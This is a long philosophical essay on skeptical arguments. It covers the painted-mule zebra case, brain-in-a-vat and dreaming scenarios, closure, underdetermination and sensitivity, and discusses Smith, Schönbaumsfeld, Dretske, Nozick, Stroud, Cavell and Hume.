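Smith concedes that Pritchard's reply may work against the hypothesis as Dretske stated it, so he enlarges the hypothesis. In his version, zoos are generally trustworthy and seldom have any interest in deceiving the public, but this zoo is an exception and the animals in the pen are disguised mules. Zula cannot answer this by pointing out that zoos are generally trustworthy, because that is now part of the hypothesis. If she adds that a disguise would be expensive, the skeptic can add that this zoo paid for it anyway.

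Smith supports this move with a third principle, that what a hypothesis entails is not evidence against it. If a hypothesis *H* entails a claim *P*, then *H* would be false if *P* were false. So when we learn that *P* is true, we eliminate one of the ways in which *H* could have been false, and we should be more confident of *H* if anything. The proof takes one line:

Pr(*H* given *P*) = Pr(*H* and *P*) / Pr(*P*) = Pr(*H*) / Pr(*P*) ≥ Pr(*H*)

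The second equality holds because, when *H* entails *P*, "*H* and *P*" is true in exactly the cases where *H* is true. The last step follows because Pr(*P*) is never greater than 1. For example, let *P* be the claim that zoos are generally honest, and let *H* be the enlarged hypothesis that zoos are generally honest but this one is showing disguised mules. Suppose Zula, before she learns anything about zoos, gives *P* a probability of 0.8 and *H* 0.02. When she learns that *P* is true, her probability for *H* rises to 0.02/0.8, or 0.025.

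The skeptic can now repeat the original argument. Zula has no evidence against the enlarged hypothesis, so she is not in a position to know that it is false. But if she knew that the animals were zebras, she would be in a position to know that the hypothesis is false. So she does not know that they are zebras.

### A thousand cuts

Smith points out that the same method works for almost any claim. We take all of a person's evidence, *E*, and a claim she believes on the basis of it, *P*, and form the hypothesis that *E* is true and *P* is false. Suppose a woman has read on the departure board that her train leaves at 9:15. The skeptic can propose that the board shows 9:15, that such boards are nearly always right, that a staff member has just confirmed the time, and that the train nevertheless leaves at 9:20. This hypothesis fits all her evidence and conflicts with very little else that she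 believes.

Smith thinks that admitting we don't know what is in the zebra pen, though it may seem harmless, would set a precedent for nearly everything else. He imagines a skeptic who challenges our ordinary beliefs one at a time, so that the damage builds up gradually instead of coming from a single argument. This skeptic does not deny that there is an external world, so a proof that it exists would not stop him.

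The recipe does not work if the evidence makes the target claim certain. Pritchard mentions a view on which Zula's evidence can do this. If conditions are good, her reason for believing that the animal is a zebra may be that she *sees* that it is one, and nobody can see that an animal is a zebra unless it is. This applies McDowell's view of seeing that somebody is in pain to zebras. Carter and Pritchard expect many people to balk at the idea that Zula's untrained eyes could give her evidence that rules out disguised mules. The view also wouldn't help the woman at the station, who can't yet see her train leaving.

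The three principles together rule out knowledge based on inconclusive evidence. Suppose someone knows *P* on the basis of evidence that does not make it certain. Then all her evidence could be true and *P* false. Her evidence does not count against this possibility, because the evidence is true in it. So she is not in a position to know that the possibility is not actual. But if she knows *P*, then by closure she is in a position to know this. The principles therefore imply that she does not know *P*. This is infallibilism, which most epistemologists reject. A fallibilist who accepts closure has to give up one of the other two principles, and Smith thinks we should examine these principles instead of arguing about particular scenarios.

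The trouble seems to be that "evidence against" a hypothesis can mean either evidence that makes it less probable or evidence on which it is improbable. Suppose that Zula at first gives the plain hypothesis, that the animals are disguised mules, a probability of 0.1, with 0.02 for the case in which zoos are generally honest and 0.08 for the case in which they are not. When she learns that zoos are generally honest, the probability of the plain hypothesis falls from 0.1 to 0.025, while that of the enlarged hypothesis, which adds that zoos are generally honest, rises from 0.02 to 0.025. The two are now equally probable because she has become certain of the only thing that distinguished them. Zula's evidence therefore doesn't lower the probability of the skeptic's enlarged hypothesis, but that hypothesis is still no more likely than the plain one, which Pritchard thought she could dismiss.

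If having evidence against a hypothesis means that the hypothesis is improbable given one's evidence, then Zula has evidence against the enlarged hypothesis, and the third principle is false. If it means that one's evidence lowered the probability of the hypothesis, then the third principle is true, but it is no longer obvious that knowledge requires such evidence. The skeptic needs the third principle and the principle about knowledge to both be true in the same sense of "having evidence against".

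In a later paper, *Underdetermination and Closure*, Smith uses a similar example against a related skeptical argument. I throw a fair die and it lands out of view. The hypothesis that I had the experience of throwing it and it landed on six fits my experience perfectly. So does the hypothesis that I had this experience and it landed on a number from one to five. But I still have more reason to believe that it landed on a number from one to five. Smith thinks the skeptical argument from closure depends on contentious assumptions that a non-skeptic need not accept.

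A skeptic could reply that we never know a hypothesis is false just because it is improbable. A woman who holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery has an excellent reason to think that it will lose, but many people would say that she doesn't know this until the draw. If they are right, it may not help Zula that the enlarged hypothesis is improbable. But the woman knows that some ticket just like hers will win, and Zula has no comparable reason to think that some zoo just like this one is showing painted mules.

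Other philosophers give up one of the principles. Stine (1976) holds that we know the animal is a zebra even though we have no evidence that it is not a painted mule, because in normal circumstances we do not need to reject that hypothesis. Anyone who agrees with this and accepts closure must give up the principle that knowledge requires evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that James Pryor and Jonathan Vogel argue against the principle that what a hypothesis entails is not evidence against it.

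### What a local scenario takes for granted

Smith's skeptic starts with a doubt about zebras and ends up doubting nearly everything. Schönbaumsfeld, in *How Threatening are Local Sceptical Scenarios?*, argues that we cannot infer from local scenarios that all our perceptual beliefs might be false. She distinguishes three versions of the brain-in-a-vat scenario that philosophers often conflate.

In recent envatment, scientists put my brain in a vat after I have lived an ordinary life. I wrongly think there is a computer or a tree in front of me, but I am still right that London is the capital of England and that cats are mammals, since I learned these facts while my senses were working and they do not depend on what I perceive now. In lifelong envatment, a world exists outside the vat, but I have never perceived it. In what Schönbaumsfeld calls "nothing but" envatment, there may be nothing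 except me and my vat, and nobody who built it or looks after it. The vat is then only a metaphor for a mind that has experiences without an outside world.

Schönbaumsfeld classes recent envatment as local and the other two as global. Recent envatment presupposes a world with brains and vats in it and a time when the victim perceived that world correctly. So someone who takes it seriously has no reason yet to doubt that there is a world or that anyone has ever perceived it.

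Schönbaumsfeld thinks that ordinary illusions work in the same way. A square tower looks round from a distance. Someone who discovers this relies on having seen up close that the tower is square, and on the tower not having changed shape in between. If they trusted none of their perceptions, they could report that they had seen something round and later something square. They could not conclude that either experience had misled them, because they would have no reason to think they had seen the same thing twice. She concludes that the possibility of perceptual error presupposes that perception generally works well, and so does not show that perception in general is defective.

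This is more than the example supports. To discover that the tower fooled her, the observer needs a few trustworthy perceptions, but most of her others could still be wrong. The example also covers only mistakes that people discover, and people can make mistakes they never discover. But it does show that a skeptic cannot infer from discovered errors that no perception is ever trustworthy, because if none were, nobody could have discovered those errors.

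### Counterfeit coins

Ryle's remark about counterfeit coins seems to support her, since it suggests that any one coin may be counterfeit but that they cannot all be.

The comparison with counterfeit coins allows for a lot of error. Every coin in my purse could be counterfeit as long as other people have genuine ones. If forgers have melted down all the genuine coins, every coin now in circulation could be counterfeit. A forger could even copy a coin that the mint has designed and announced but not yet struck, so counterfeits could exist before any genuine coin did.

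Ryle's remark about counterfeit coins does not rule out recent or lifelong envatment. Recent envatment is like having a purse full of counterfeits after years of handling good money. Lifelong envatment is like never having had a genuine coin although other people have plenty, since the scientists who tend the vat can presumably see it. The remark bears only on "nothing but" envatment, in which nobody has ever perceived anything. Even there, a skeptic can answer that I need only the idea of a genuine perception, just as a forger needs only the idea of a genuine coin.

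Wittgenstein thought this answer was not available. Schönbaumsfeld quotes him asking whether the hypothesis that none of the things around us exist would not be like the hypothesis "of our having miscalculated in all our calculations". Someone who has never calculated correctly has never calculated at all, rather than calculated badly many times, and it is unclear what she could mean by "calculate". Schönbaumsfeld thinks the skeptic must likewise explain what "physical object" means if nobody has ever correctly identified one.

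This argument is stronger than the one about coins, but it depends on a view about how words get their meaning. People understand some words for things nobody has ever come across, such as "unicorn", but they can explain that word by mentioning horses and horns. It is hard to see what a skeptic could mention to explain "physical object" if he has never perceived one.

### From each to all

In *Epistemic Angst, Intellectual Courage and Radical Scepticism*, Schönbaumsfeld calls it a fallacy to move from "we could be wrong in any one case" to "we could be wrong in every case at once". She is right. Suppose a teacher knows that exactly one of her thirty pupils broke a window. As far as she knows, any one of them may be guilty, but they cannot all be.

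Smith's skeptic does not commit this fallacy, because he never says that all our beliefs may be false together. He says of each belief that we do not know it, and this can be true even if most of our beliefs are true. The teacher has no doubt that twenty-nine of her pupils are innocent, but there is no pupil she knows to be innocent. In the same way, a person could be sure that her senses are usually accurate without knowing that they are accurate on any particular occasion.

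The skeptic can even use recent envatment in this way. I cannot prove today, and could not have proved on any earlier day, that scientists had not put my brain in a vat the night before. If I can learn something through my senses on a given day only if I know that I am not in a vat that day, then I have never learned anything through my senses, although I have certainly not been recently envatted on every day of my life. Each scenario is local and presupposes that I once perceived the world correctly, but together they take away all my perceptual knowledge without anyone having to suppose that all my perceptions are false.

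So Schönbaumsfeld's and Smith's conclusions are compatible. Schönbaumsfeld denies that local doubts show that everything we perceive might be an illusion, while Smith argues that such doubts could deprive us of nearly everything we claim to know. She even thinks that we probably have more false beliefs than true ones, but that we could in principle find out which ones are false, and she considers this a reason to try harder.

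They come closer to a real disagreement about whether we have to rule out a possibility that we have been given no reason to believe. Schönbaumsfeld thinks we don't, because perception is innocent until proven guilty. She borrows an example from Peter Klein. If I see Publius in the street, a bystander may suggest that it is really Magicus's dog, which Magicus has turned into an exact duplicate of Publius. I do not need to rule this out unless I have grounds for thinking that Magicus has the ability, the opportunity and a motive. Similarly, she thinks zoo visitors can learn that the animal is a zebra by seeing that it is, and may rely on what they know about zoos, unless they have a specific reason to suspect a hoax, such as desperate austerity measures.

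Smith's skeptic will say that the enlarged hypothesis already includes what she knows about zoos. Whether this reply works depends on the principle of no knowledge without evidence, which applies even to far-fetched possibilities. If the principle is true, the skeptic only has to describe the exceptional zoo, not show that it is at all likely. If we may ignore possibilities that no evidence supports, even his first doubt fails. Whether single doubts add up therefore matters less than whether the doubt about the zebras is a good one.

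### Where dreaming belongs

The Now Dreaming Doubt is like recent envatment, since it allows that the meditator has been awake at other times. When Stroud extends it to everything the meditator has learned through his senses, he reasons as in the case of the vat on successive days. Stroud avoids the fallacy because he doesn't need to claim that the meditator may have been dreaming all his life.

The Always Dreaming Doubt resembles "nothing but" envatment, since it leaves open whether there is any world outside the meditator's mind. Descartes' demon is harder to place. Schönbaumsfeld compares it to "nothing but" envatment, but says in a note that if we imagine an actual demon who causes the meditator's perceptions, the scenario is more like lifelong envatment. The second comparison fits the First Meditation better, because the meditator supposes that a powerful and cunning being is working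 hard to deceive him.

Schönbaumsfeld also objects that we could not distinguish dreaming from waking if we trusted no perceptions, but Newman's reply to the charge that the dreaming argument refutes itself applies here too. Schönbaumsfeld's warning against moving from doubt about each case to doubt about all cases together does not affect the Always Dreaming Doubt, because that doubt has a separate premise about what causes dreams. Anyone who resists this doubt has to explain why waking experiences come about differently, not just point out that most experiences are not dreams.

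## The steps that the arguments share, and where they differ

The skeptic about zebras relies openly on closure, but neither Descartes nor Hume mentions such a principle. Philosophers have nonetheless proposed three main forms that all these arguments might share. Below, *p* is something I ordinarily think I know, such as that I am sitting by the fire, and the scenario is a possibility in which I would not know it.

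The closure form runs:

1. If I know *p*, then I can know that the scenario is false.
2. I cannot know that the scenario is false.
3. So I do not know *p*.

The underdetermination form compares the evidence for two incompatible hypotheses:

1. If I know *p*, then my evidence favors *p* over the scenario.
2. My evidence does not favor *p* over the scenario.
3. So I do not know *p*.

What we can call the no-doubt form demands the removal of all doubt:

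1. If I know *p*, then there is no ground for doubting *p* that I cannot eliminate.
2. The scenario is a ground for doubting *p* that I cannot eliminate.
3. So I do not know *p*.

Olsson (2008), in *Klein on the Unity of Cartesian and Contemporary Skepticism*, sets out Peter Klein's account of grounds for doubt. A ground for doubting *p* is a claim that would leave me no longer justified in believing *p* if I added it to my beliefs. I can eliminate it by rejecting it, which requires being justified in denying it, or by neutralizing it, which requires being justified in believing something else that makes it harmless. Suppose a woman reads on the departure board that her train leaves at 9:15, and then hears that the board has been faulty all week. She cannot reject the claim that the board is faulty, but she can neutralize it if a guard has confirmed the time.

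The closure form requires more of a knower than the underdetermination form does. A juror may have better evidence that the defendant is guilty than that he is innocent, and still not know that he isn't innocent. For this reason, Pritchard thinks in *The Sources of Scepticism* that the underdetermination principle is the weaker of the two and the harder to reject. If the underdetermination principle were false, I could know that I am sitting while recognizing that I have no better reason to believe this than to believe that I am standing. A philosopher who answers the closure form by rejecting closure may still have to answer the underdetermination form.

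The no-doubt form is more closely tied to closure. Klein argued that its first step rests on a principle that entails closure. In the zebra case, on his reasoning, a zoo visitor who came to believe that the animals were painted mules would no longer be justified in believing that they were zebras. She could not neutralize this doubt, because nothing she might add would make a painted mule a zebra. So if she is justified in believing that they are zebras, she must also be justified in denying that they are painted mules, as closure requires. Olsson found gaps in Klein's proof and suggested repairing it by extending the principle to every potential ground for doubt. The repaired proof yields closure only for claims that cannot both be true, which is all a skeptic needs. Anyone who rejects closure in the zebra case must therefore also reject the extended principle.

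### Which form Descartes used

Commentators have found all three forms in Descartes. According to Smith, they often read his argument as an underdetermination argument and occasionally as a closure argument. Dretske wrote in *Epistemic Operators* that arguments about dreams and demons follow the closure pattern. Klein finds the no-doubt form, and thinks the decisive ground for doubt is that the meditator's mind may be untrustworthy. The meditator cannot eliminate this doubt without relying on the same mind.

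Klein's reading fits the First Meditation best, because Descartes' method treats any reason for doubt as sufficient. The Always Dreaming Doubt is closer to the underdetermination form, since the meditator has two hypotheses about what causes his sensations and finds nothing that favors the usual one. Closure is harder to find in the text, because the meditator complains that he has no certain marks of being awake, not that he would have to know some further fact that follows from his sitting by the fire.

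### Four arguments in three forms

| | Closure | Underdetermination | No doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | Needs an extra requirement, because what I dream may be true | Applies to "I see a fire", if my evidence is only how things seem | Applies directly |
| Automata | Applies to "she is in pain", but is idle for "she has a mind" | Applies, since her behavior fits both hypotheses | Applies if I cannot justify denying that she is an automaton |
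| Sunrise | Idle | Applies, with Hume's reason for step 2 | Applies if I cannot justify denying that nature will change |
| Mules | Applies directly | Weak, because what visitors know about zoos favors zebras | Weak by everyday standards, for the same reason |

The closure form adds nothing to the argument when the scenario is only that *p* is false. Suppose I think that my neighbor has a mind, and the scenario is that she is a mindless automaton. Step 2 is then the claim that I cannot know that she isn't mindless, which is already the skeptic's conclusion. The argument needs closure if I start from the belief that she is in pain, because I then have to infer that she has a mind.

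The same thing happens with the sunrise if the scenario is just that the sun will not rise tomorrow. A skeptic can offer a more elaborate scenario, and *A General Pattern of Skeptical Argument* mentions one in which the world is about to be annihilated. But the skeptic must then explain why I can't know that this is false, and the best answer is that all my evidence of the world's stability comes from the past, which is Hume's argument again. That argument needs only the possibility that the course of nature might change, and doesn't require anyone to be deceived.

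Dreaming fits the no-doubt form easily, because a ground for doubt can be compatible with the belief it casts doubt on. If the meditator learned that he was dreaming, he would no longer be justified in believing that he was by the fire, even though he might be there. The form also explains why Stroud's sleeping physicist keeps his knowledge of physics. He can neutralize the thought that he is dreaming by recalling that he learned it years ago, unless the skeptic also asks whether he was awake then.

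### A true dream and Stroud's requirement

G. E. Moore told a story about a Duke of Devonshire who dreamed that he was giving a speech to the House of Lords and woke to find that he was giving one. Stroud uses the story to show why closure alone does not produce the argument from dreaming. What the duke dreamed was true, so a man can be speaking in the House of Lords while dreaming that he is. Similarly, the meditator's sitting by the fire doesn't entail that he is awake. Closure therefore doesn't imply that if he knows he is by the fire, he can know that he is not dreaming.

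Dretske avoids the problem by choosing a scenario in which the belief is false. If there is a real chair in front of me, the chair is not merely a figment of my imagination. The meditator could similarly suppose that he is dreaming in bed, since he cannot be in bed and sitting by the fire at once. But he would need a different scenario for his belief that it is snowing outside, which could be true while he was in bed. The duke's story also suggests that falsehood is not the real trouble, since his belief was true and he still lacked knowledge.

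Stroud uses everyday examples to look for a better explanation than closure of why knowing something requires ruling out other possibilities. Suppose a man says there is a goldfinch in the garden because he can see that the bird is yellow. He does not know that it is a goldfinch until he can rule out that it is a canary. Closure explains why, since no goldfinch is a canary. But suppose a juror believes, only on the word of some witnesses, that a suspect was in Cleveland on the night of a crime. If he comes to suspect that the witnesses made up the story, he has to rule this out to know that the suspect was there. Closure does not explain why, because the suspect could have been in Cleveland without the witnesses' knowledge while they lied to protect him.

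Stroud suggests that something like a stronger requirement may apply: to know *p*, a person must know that everything she knows to be incompatible with her *knowing* *p* is false. The juror could not know where the suspect was if the only witnesses had made up their story. The meditator could not know through his senses that he is by the fire if he were dreaming it. So he must know that he is not dreaming, which is step 4 of Stroud's version of the argument.

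Nobody could satisfy this requirement for beliefs about the world. Suppose there were a test that only people who are awake can pass. To use it, the meditator would have to know that he had passed it and not dreamed that he had. That is also knowledge about the world, so he would need a second test to establish that he had not dreamed the first, and then a third. He would also need to have learned that the test was reliable, and to learn that, he would already have had to know that he was awake.

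But the requirement has consequences that even a skeptic should find hard to accept. A course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), takes Stroud to mean that a person must rule out the incompatible possibilities *before* she can know *p*. One such possibility is that *p* is false. To rule that out she must know *p*, so she must know *p* before she knows it. Without the word "before", she must still know that she does not fail to know *p*, so she must know that she knows it. By the same reasoning she must know that she knows that she knows it, and so on. But a toddler who knows where her shoes are has probably never thought about whether she knows it.

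Stroud's requirement is closely connected to closure. If the meditator knew that he knew through his senses that he was by the fire, closure would imply that he could know he was not dreaming. A philosopher who accepts closure can therefore reject Stroud's requirement by denying that people always know that they know. She still has to explain why the juror must rule out a conspiracy, but Stroud's example begins with the juror coming to suspect one. The example may show only that we have to rule out possibilities we have some reason to suspect, in which case the meditator would need a reason to suspect that he is dreaming before it applied to him. Stroud doubts that we follow any requirement like this in everyday life, because if we did, nobody would know anything about the world.

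*Shattring a Cartesian Sceptical Dream* (2004) points out that the skeptic also requires the knowledge that one is not dreaming to be an extra piece of knowledge, beyond knowing *p*. Otherwise the meditator could reply that in knowing that he sees the fire, he already knows that he isn't merely dreaming it.

### Doubting the evidence and doubting the inference

If the meditator is dreaming, he is wrong about his evidence as well as about the fire, because he thinks he can see the flames and he can't. A skeptic about other minds can agree that my neighbor touched the stove, cried out and pulled her hand away, and deny only that I may infer that it hurt. Hume likewise accepts that the sun has risen every day so far and asks what entitles me to infer that it will rise again. The zebra skeptic also accepts the evidence, since the animals do have stripes and there is a sign on the pen.

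The arguments also differ in whether more evidence could help. A zoo visitor unsure whether an animal is a zebra can ask for a DNA test, which would give her evidence that the stripes do not. If the meditator looks again at the fire, or asks a friend whether it is there, he may be dreaming the second look or the friend. Another thousand sunrises would not help against Hume either, but for a different reason. Even if I were sure that I had seen them all, I would not have shown that they are evidence about the next day.

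Whether the dreaming argument differs from the arguments about other minds and induction depends on what we count as evidence. *A General Pattern of Skeptical Argument* starts from the premise that a person is directly aware only of her own present experiences. On this view, the meditator has the same evidence whether he is awake or dreaming, since it seems to him either way that there is a fire, and he has to infer the fire from that evidence. The dreaming argument then challenges an inference, as do the doubts about automata and tomorrow's sunrise. A philosopher who thinks that we see fires, rather than infer them from how things seem, will insist that the dreaming argument is different from the other two.

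That paper also limits the role of scenarios to showing that a person cannot deduce her beliefs about the world from her experiences. But most good reasoning outside mathematics is not deductive, so the skeptic still has to show that no other kind of inference supports those beliefs. Describing a world of automata, however vividly, does not show this.

### Dretske's case against closure

In the version of closure that Alspector-Kelly adopts in *Epistemic Closure*, a person who knows one thing, and believes a second because it follows from the first, also knows the second. The principle is limited to beliefs formed this way because nobody knows everything that follows from what she knows. For example, someone can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing every theorem. Most philosophers find the principle so plausible that they expect anyone who denies it to give a good reason.

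Dretske's zebra example is one reason, but he also gave a more general argument. If it is true that tomatoes are growing in an apple tree, then it is true that physical objects are growing there. Yet it may be strange that tomatoes are growing there without being strange that physical objects are. Whatever follows from a true claim is also true, but what follows from a strange claim need not be strange. Dretske thought that knowledge falls between the two, extending to some consequences of what is known but not others. Someone who knows that it is cold and wet knows that it is wet, but someone who knows that the animals are zebras need not know that they are not painted mules.

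Dretske compared knowing with explaining. Suppose Brenda ordered no dessert because she was full. If she ordered no dessert, then she did not order one and throw it at the waiter, but her being full does not explain why she didn't do that. It explains why she ordered no dessert *rather than* ordering one and eating it. Dretske thought that we also know things only in contrast to a limited range of alternatives, which he called relevant. Someone at the zoo can know that the animals in a pen are zebras, as opposed to other animals that might have been there, without knowing that they are not painted mules.

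Dretske admitted that an argument from analogy is weak, and his has an obvious difficulty. A waiter who knows that Brenda ordered no dessert can work out that she did not order one and throw it at him. If he does, he seems to know it, although he still cannot explain why she didn't. The zebra example is not decisive either. The animals' stripes are evidence that they are zebras, but not that they aren't painted mules. Closure does not require the same evidence to support both claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Skepticism*, such cases count at most against the principle that evidence for a claim is also evidence for what follows from it.

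### Nozick's sensitivity condition

Nozick (1981) rejected closure because of his theory of knowledge. He proposed that a person knows *p* only if she would not believe *p* if it were false, a condition called sensitivity. To apply it, we consider the situations in which *p* is false, take the one most like the actual situation, and ask whether she would still believe *p*.

My belief that I have hands is sensitive. If I had no hands, I would most likely have lost them in an accident, and I would see that they were gone and not believe that I had them. My belief that I am not a handless brain in a vat is not sensitive, because if I were one, everything would seem to me just as it does now and I would still believe that I was not. So on Nozick's view, I can know that I have hands but cannot know that I am not a handless brain in a vat, even though having hands entails not being one. On this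 view, the skeptic is right about step 2 of the closure form but wrong about step 1.

Nozick saw that he had to refine the condition. A grandmother can see that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was well, so she would still believe it, though not from looking at him. Nozick therefore asked whether she would still hold the belief *by the same method* if it were false.

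Even with this change, the condition excludes some ordinary knowledge. Suppose a woman leaves a glass of iced lemonade in the hot sun for four hours and infers, indoors, that the ice has melted. If the ice had not melted, that would be because someone had put the glass in the fridge without telling her, and she would still infer that it had melted. By Nozick's condition she does not know that the ice has melted, though most people would say that she does. Her inference is from the observed to the unobserved, the kind that Hume questioned. So the condition preserves my knowledge that I have hands against the brain-in-a-vat argument, but it excludes some knowledge gained by induction.

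Denying closure also leads people to say things that sound contradictory, such as "I know I have hands, but for all I know I am a handless brain in a vat". Alspector-Kelly defends similar remarks about other people. In his example, he asks a ticket agent whether the posted train schedule has changed while his wife is getting coffee, and learns that it has not. It seems fair to say that his wife knows when the train leaves, even though she, unlike him, does not know that the schedule hasn't changed. The example makes denying closure less odd, but a defender of closure can reply that his wife does know the schedule hasn't changed, because she knows that such schedules are usually kept up to date.

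A more serious difficulty is that it is hard to reject closure in only a few cases. "The animals are zebras" is logically equivalent to "the animals are zebras and not painted mules". If a visitor knows the first and sees that they are equivalent, she surely knows the second, and if she knows the second, she surely knows that the animals are not painted mules. Dretske accepted both steps, so he could not consistently deny that she knows this. Nozick rejected the step from a conjunction to one of its parts, but he accepted that anyone who knows one thing can know that either it or something else is true. This leads to the same problem, because "I have hands or I am not a handless brain in a vat" is equivalent to "I am not a handless brain in a vat".

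Keeping closure also creates a problem. A man who remembers parking in space 3b half an hour ago seems to know that his car is there. If it is there, nobody has stolen it and driven it away. Many people hesitate to say he knows that nobody has, because cars do get stolen and he has not gone back to look. But if he doesn't know it, then by closure he doesn't know where his car is. A defender of closure has to say either that the man knows nobody has taken the car, or that people know much less about where they left things than they suppose. The first answer seems better than the second, and better than giving up the steps that Dretske accepted.

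### What evidence can favor

The underdetermination principle is hard to fault, so critics have focused on step 2, the claim that my evidence does not favor *p* over the scenario. The usual reason for accepting step 2 is that *p* and the scenario fit my experience equally well. In 1994 Anthony Brueckner pointed out that this reason assumes evidence favors only what it entails, which he called an embarrassment. If evidence can never favor one hypothesis over a rival that also fits it, then evidence that favors *p* over every rival must rule them all out, including the bare possibility that *p* is false, and so must entail *p*.

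Smith makes the same criticism, and his example of a fair die thrown out of view shows that the assumption is false. His experience fits a six as well as it fits a lower number, but he has much better reason to believe that the die landed on a lower number. A skeptic might answer that the vat scenario does more than fit my experience, because we can describe the scenario so that it entails that experience. Smith replies that this changes nothing, because we can turn any rival that fits my experience into one that entails it by adding a description of the experience. If evidence could not count against such rivals, it would again favor only what it entails.

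Step 2 of the closure form, that I cannot know that the scenario is false, also needs support. If the skeptic's reason is that the scenario fits my experience, that reason leads directly to skepticism, without closure. If the reason is that the scenario entails my experience, that alone does not commit the skeptic to infallibilism. But once we admit that evidence can favor one hypothesis over a rival that entails the evidence, Smith sees no good reason to deny that we could know the rival to be false. A skeptic may say instead that I have never investigated the scenario and could not convince someone who takes it seriously. Smith notes that this is more persuasive for local scenarios such as the painted mules, since the visitor could test for them and hasn't. It would be odd to demand a test for the vat scenario, since nobody could carry one out.

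Brueckner went further and claimed that both forms rest on infallibilism. Briesen (2010), in *Reconsidering Closure, Underdetermination, and Infallibilism*, argues that he was wrong about this and about how closely the two forms are related. A skeptic could look for another reason to accept step 2. He might say that the die is a poor comparison, because we know a good deal about dice and he has put all our background knowledge in doubt. Smith answers that this needs its own argument, and that repeating that everything would seem the same doesn't provide one. His reply is fair, although the die example doesn't show what favors being awake over dreaming.

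Hume does give a separate argument for step 2. He argues that any reason for thinking that past sunrises favor another would take the uniformity of nature for granted. He could say the same about the die, since we rely on past experience when we expect a fair die to keep behaving like one. His argument does not assume that past sunrises could favor another only by entailing it, so pointing out that evidence can favor what it does not entail does not answer him.

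## Why the arguments aim at claims that seem certain

A traveler who mistakes a distant square tower for a round one learns to walk closer before deciding. The mistake gives her no reason to distrust what she sees at arm's length. Descartes' meditator accepts this, so he turns from distant things to the paper in his hand. He can't get any closer to it. If he doesn't know that he is holding it, there seems to be nothing he could do to improve his position, and his other beliefs from the senses look no safer. A skeptic who uses this best-case strategy picks an example of knowledge so favorable that, if it fails, no ordinary example of its kind seems safe.

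### One case that stands for the rest

Descartes draws a conclusion about everything he has learned through his senses from a single example. One example is usually not enough to support such a broad conclusion, but Stroud defends the inference by arguing that this example is representative. The meditator is healthy and alert, and the paper is right in front of him. If he still doesn't know that it is there, the reason can't be a defect peculiar to his position, so nobody else can do better. Echeverri's *Skepticism* (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, generalizes in the same way from someone who seems to see a zebra in plain view and has no reason to doubt her eyes.

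The meditator chose his example to avoid mistakes about small and distant things, and few examples would do that better. But it is not obviously the best case for knowing that one is awake, because it is easy to dream of sitting quietly by a fire. A man with his hand in Locke's furnace has better evidence that he is awake, and so, perhaps, does a woman who has spent an hour checking a proof line by line. Stroud can answer that people could dream these things too. But then the argument depends on the claim that a person could dream anything, and the favorable example only stops readers from blaming the failure to know on distance.

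### Tomatoes and goldfinches

In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), the American philosopher Stanley Cavell observed that skeptics ask about what he called "generic objects", such as a tomato, an envelope, a piece of wax or a sheet of paper. He contrasted these with J. L. Austin's example of a goldfinch. A man may fail to recognize a goldfinch because he knows little about birds or saw it in bad light, and his failure then reflects on him and not on human knowledge. Nobody needs training to recognize a tomato, so the only question left is whether there is a tomato there at all, and if he can't answer that, no expert could answer it for him.

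By this test, Dretske's zebra is more like the goldfinch than the tomato. A zoologist might notice the paint, so nobody concludes from the visitor's ignorance that seeing never gives us knowledge. This helps explain why the example seems harmless, and why Smith's skeptic has to repeat his challenge for one belief after another.

Cavell thought that generic objects also create a problem for the skeptic. We usually ask how somebody knows something when he has claimed to know it, as when a birdwatcher reports a goldfinch. The meditator is alone in his room and has told nobody that he is holding a piece of paper. Cavell concluded that the skeptic faces a dilemma. The skeptic's questions make sense only if he is examining a real claim, but a real claim is about something in particular, and its failure would not undermine knowledge in general.

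People know many things they have never claimed to know, so this objection is less damaging than it looks. A detective can sensibly ask whether the butler knew that the safe was empty, even if the butler never mentioned it. We can likewise ask whether the meditator knows about the paper, though Cavell may be right that it is unclear what would count as a good answer.

### Looking for a best case of another mind

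Cavell doubted that there is a generic object for skepticism about other minds. The person I know best may be a friend of forty years, but I know her well because of our history together, and nobody else could replace her in the example the way one tomato could replace another. If I discover that I was wrong about her, other people have no reason to think they are wrong about their friends. Cavell's example is Othello, who stakes everything on knowing Desdemona. He loses his whole world when he comes to doubt her, though the audience's is unaffected.

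Cavell also contrasted doubts about the paper in the meditator's hand, which vanish when he leaves his study, with doubts about other people, which are part of ordinary life. He thought we live with this second kind of skepticism because we could always know another person better.

Cavell is right that the thin doubt, about what other people think and feel, has no best case, but the thick doubt, about whether they have minds at all, does seem to have one. If I don't know that a child who has just shut her fingers in a door is in pain, I don't know it of anyone, and the example doesn't depend on my having met her before. A skeptic who believes zombies are possible could start from her as Descartes starts from the paper in his hand. Cavell would probably reply that the child needs comforting, not a verdict on whether she is in pain. She does need comforting, but that doesn't settle whether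 we know she is in pain.

### A best case for induction

Hume illustrates induction with conclusions that seem certain. He remarks in the *Treatise* that a man would seem ridiculous if he said it was only probable that the sun will rise tomorrow or that all men must die, although we have only experience to assure us of either. He ranks such conclusions above probabilities and calls the arguments for them "proofs", meaning arguments from experience that leave no room for doubt.

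Bertrand Russell's chicken plays the same role for induction as the distant tower does for the senses. A man feeds the chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. The chicken wrongly expected to be fed again, but it knew nothing about farming, so the natural lesson is that it should have found out more about the farmer. That lesson doesn't apply to the sunrise, because we have both a very long record and a good theory of why the sun rises. We could still add another morning to the record, though, so an even better case might be a claim about something only a moment away, such as that the floor will bear my next step.

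Hume's argument applies equally to all these predictions, so he does not need a best case. The argument concerns the step from observed to unobserved cases, which the chicken and the astronomer both take. Descartes, by contrast, has to establish something about a particular experience before he can generalize. Hume uses the sunrise mainly to stop readers from replying that better evidence would solve the problem.

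### "Not certain" and "not known"

If a skeptic shows that a claim that seemed certain is not, readers may think he has also shown that nobody knows it, which is a different conclusion. Suppose that Anna's donor card correctly lists her blood group as O.

1. Anna's evidence leaves open the possibility that the laboratory mixed up two samples.
2. So it is not certain that her blood group is O.
3. Nobody knows anything that is not certain.
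4. So Anna does not know that her blood group is O.

Step 2 follows from step 1 if "certain" means that Anna's grounds leave no possibility of error. Step 4 follows only if we also accept step 3, which is infallibilism. A fallibilist accepts steps 1 and 2 but still holds that Anna knows her blood group. She may no longer know it if she later hears that the laboratory mixed up dozens of samples that week, but so far she has heard nothing like that.

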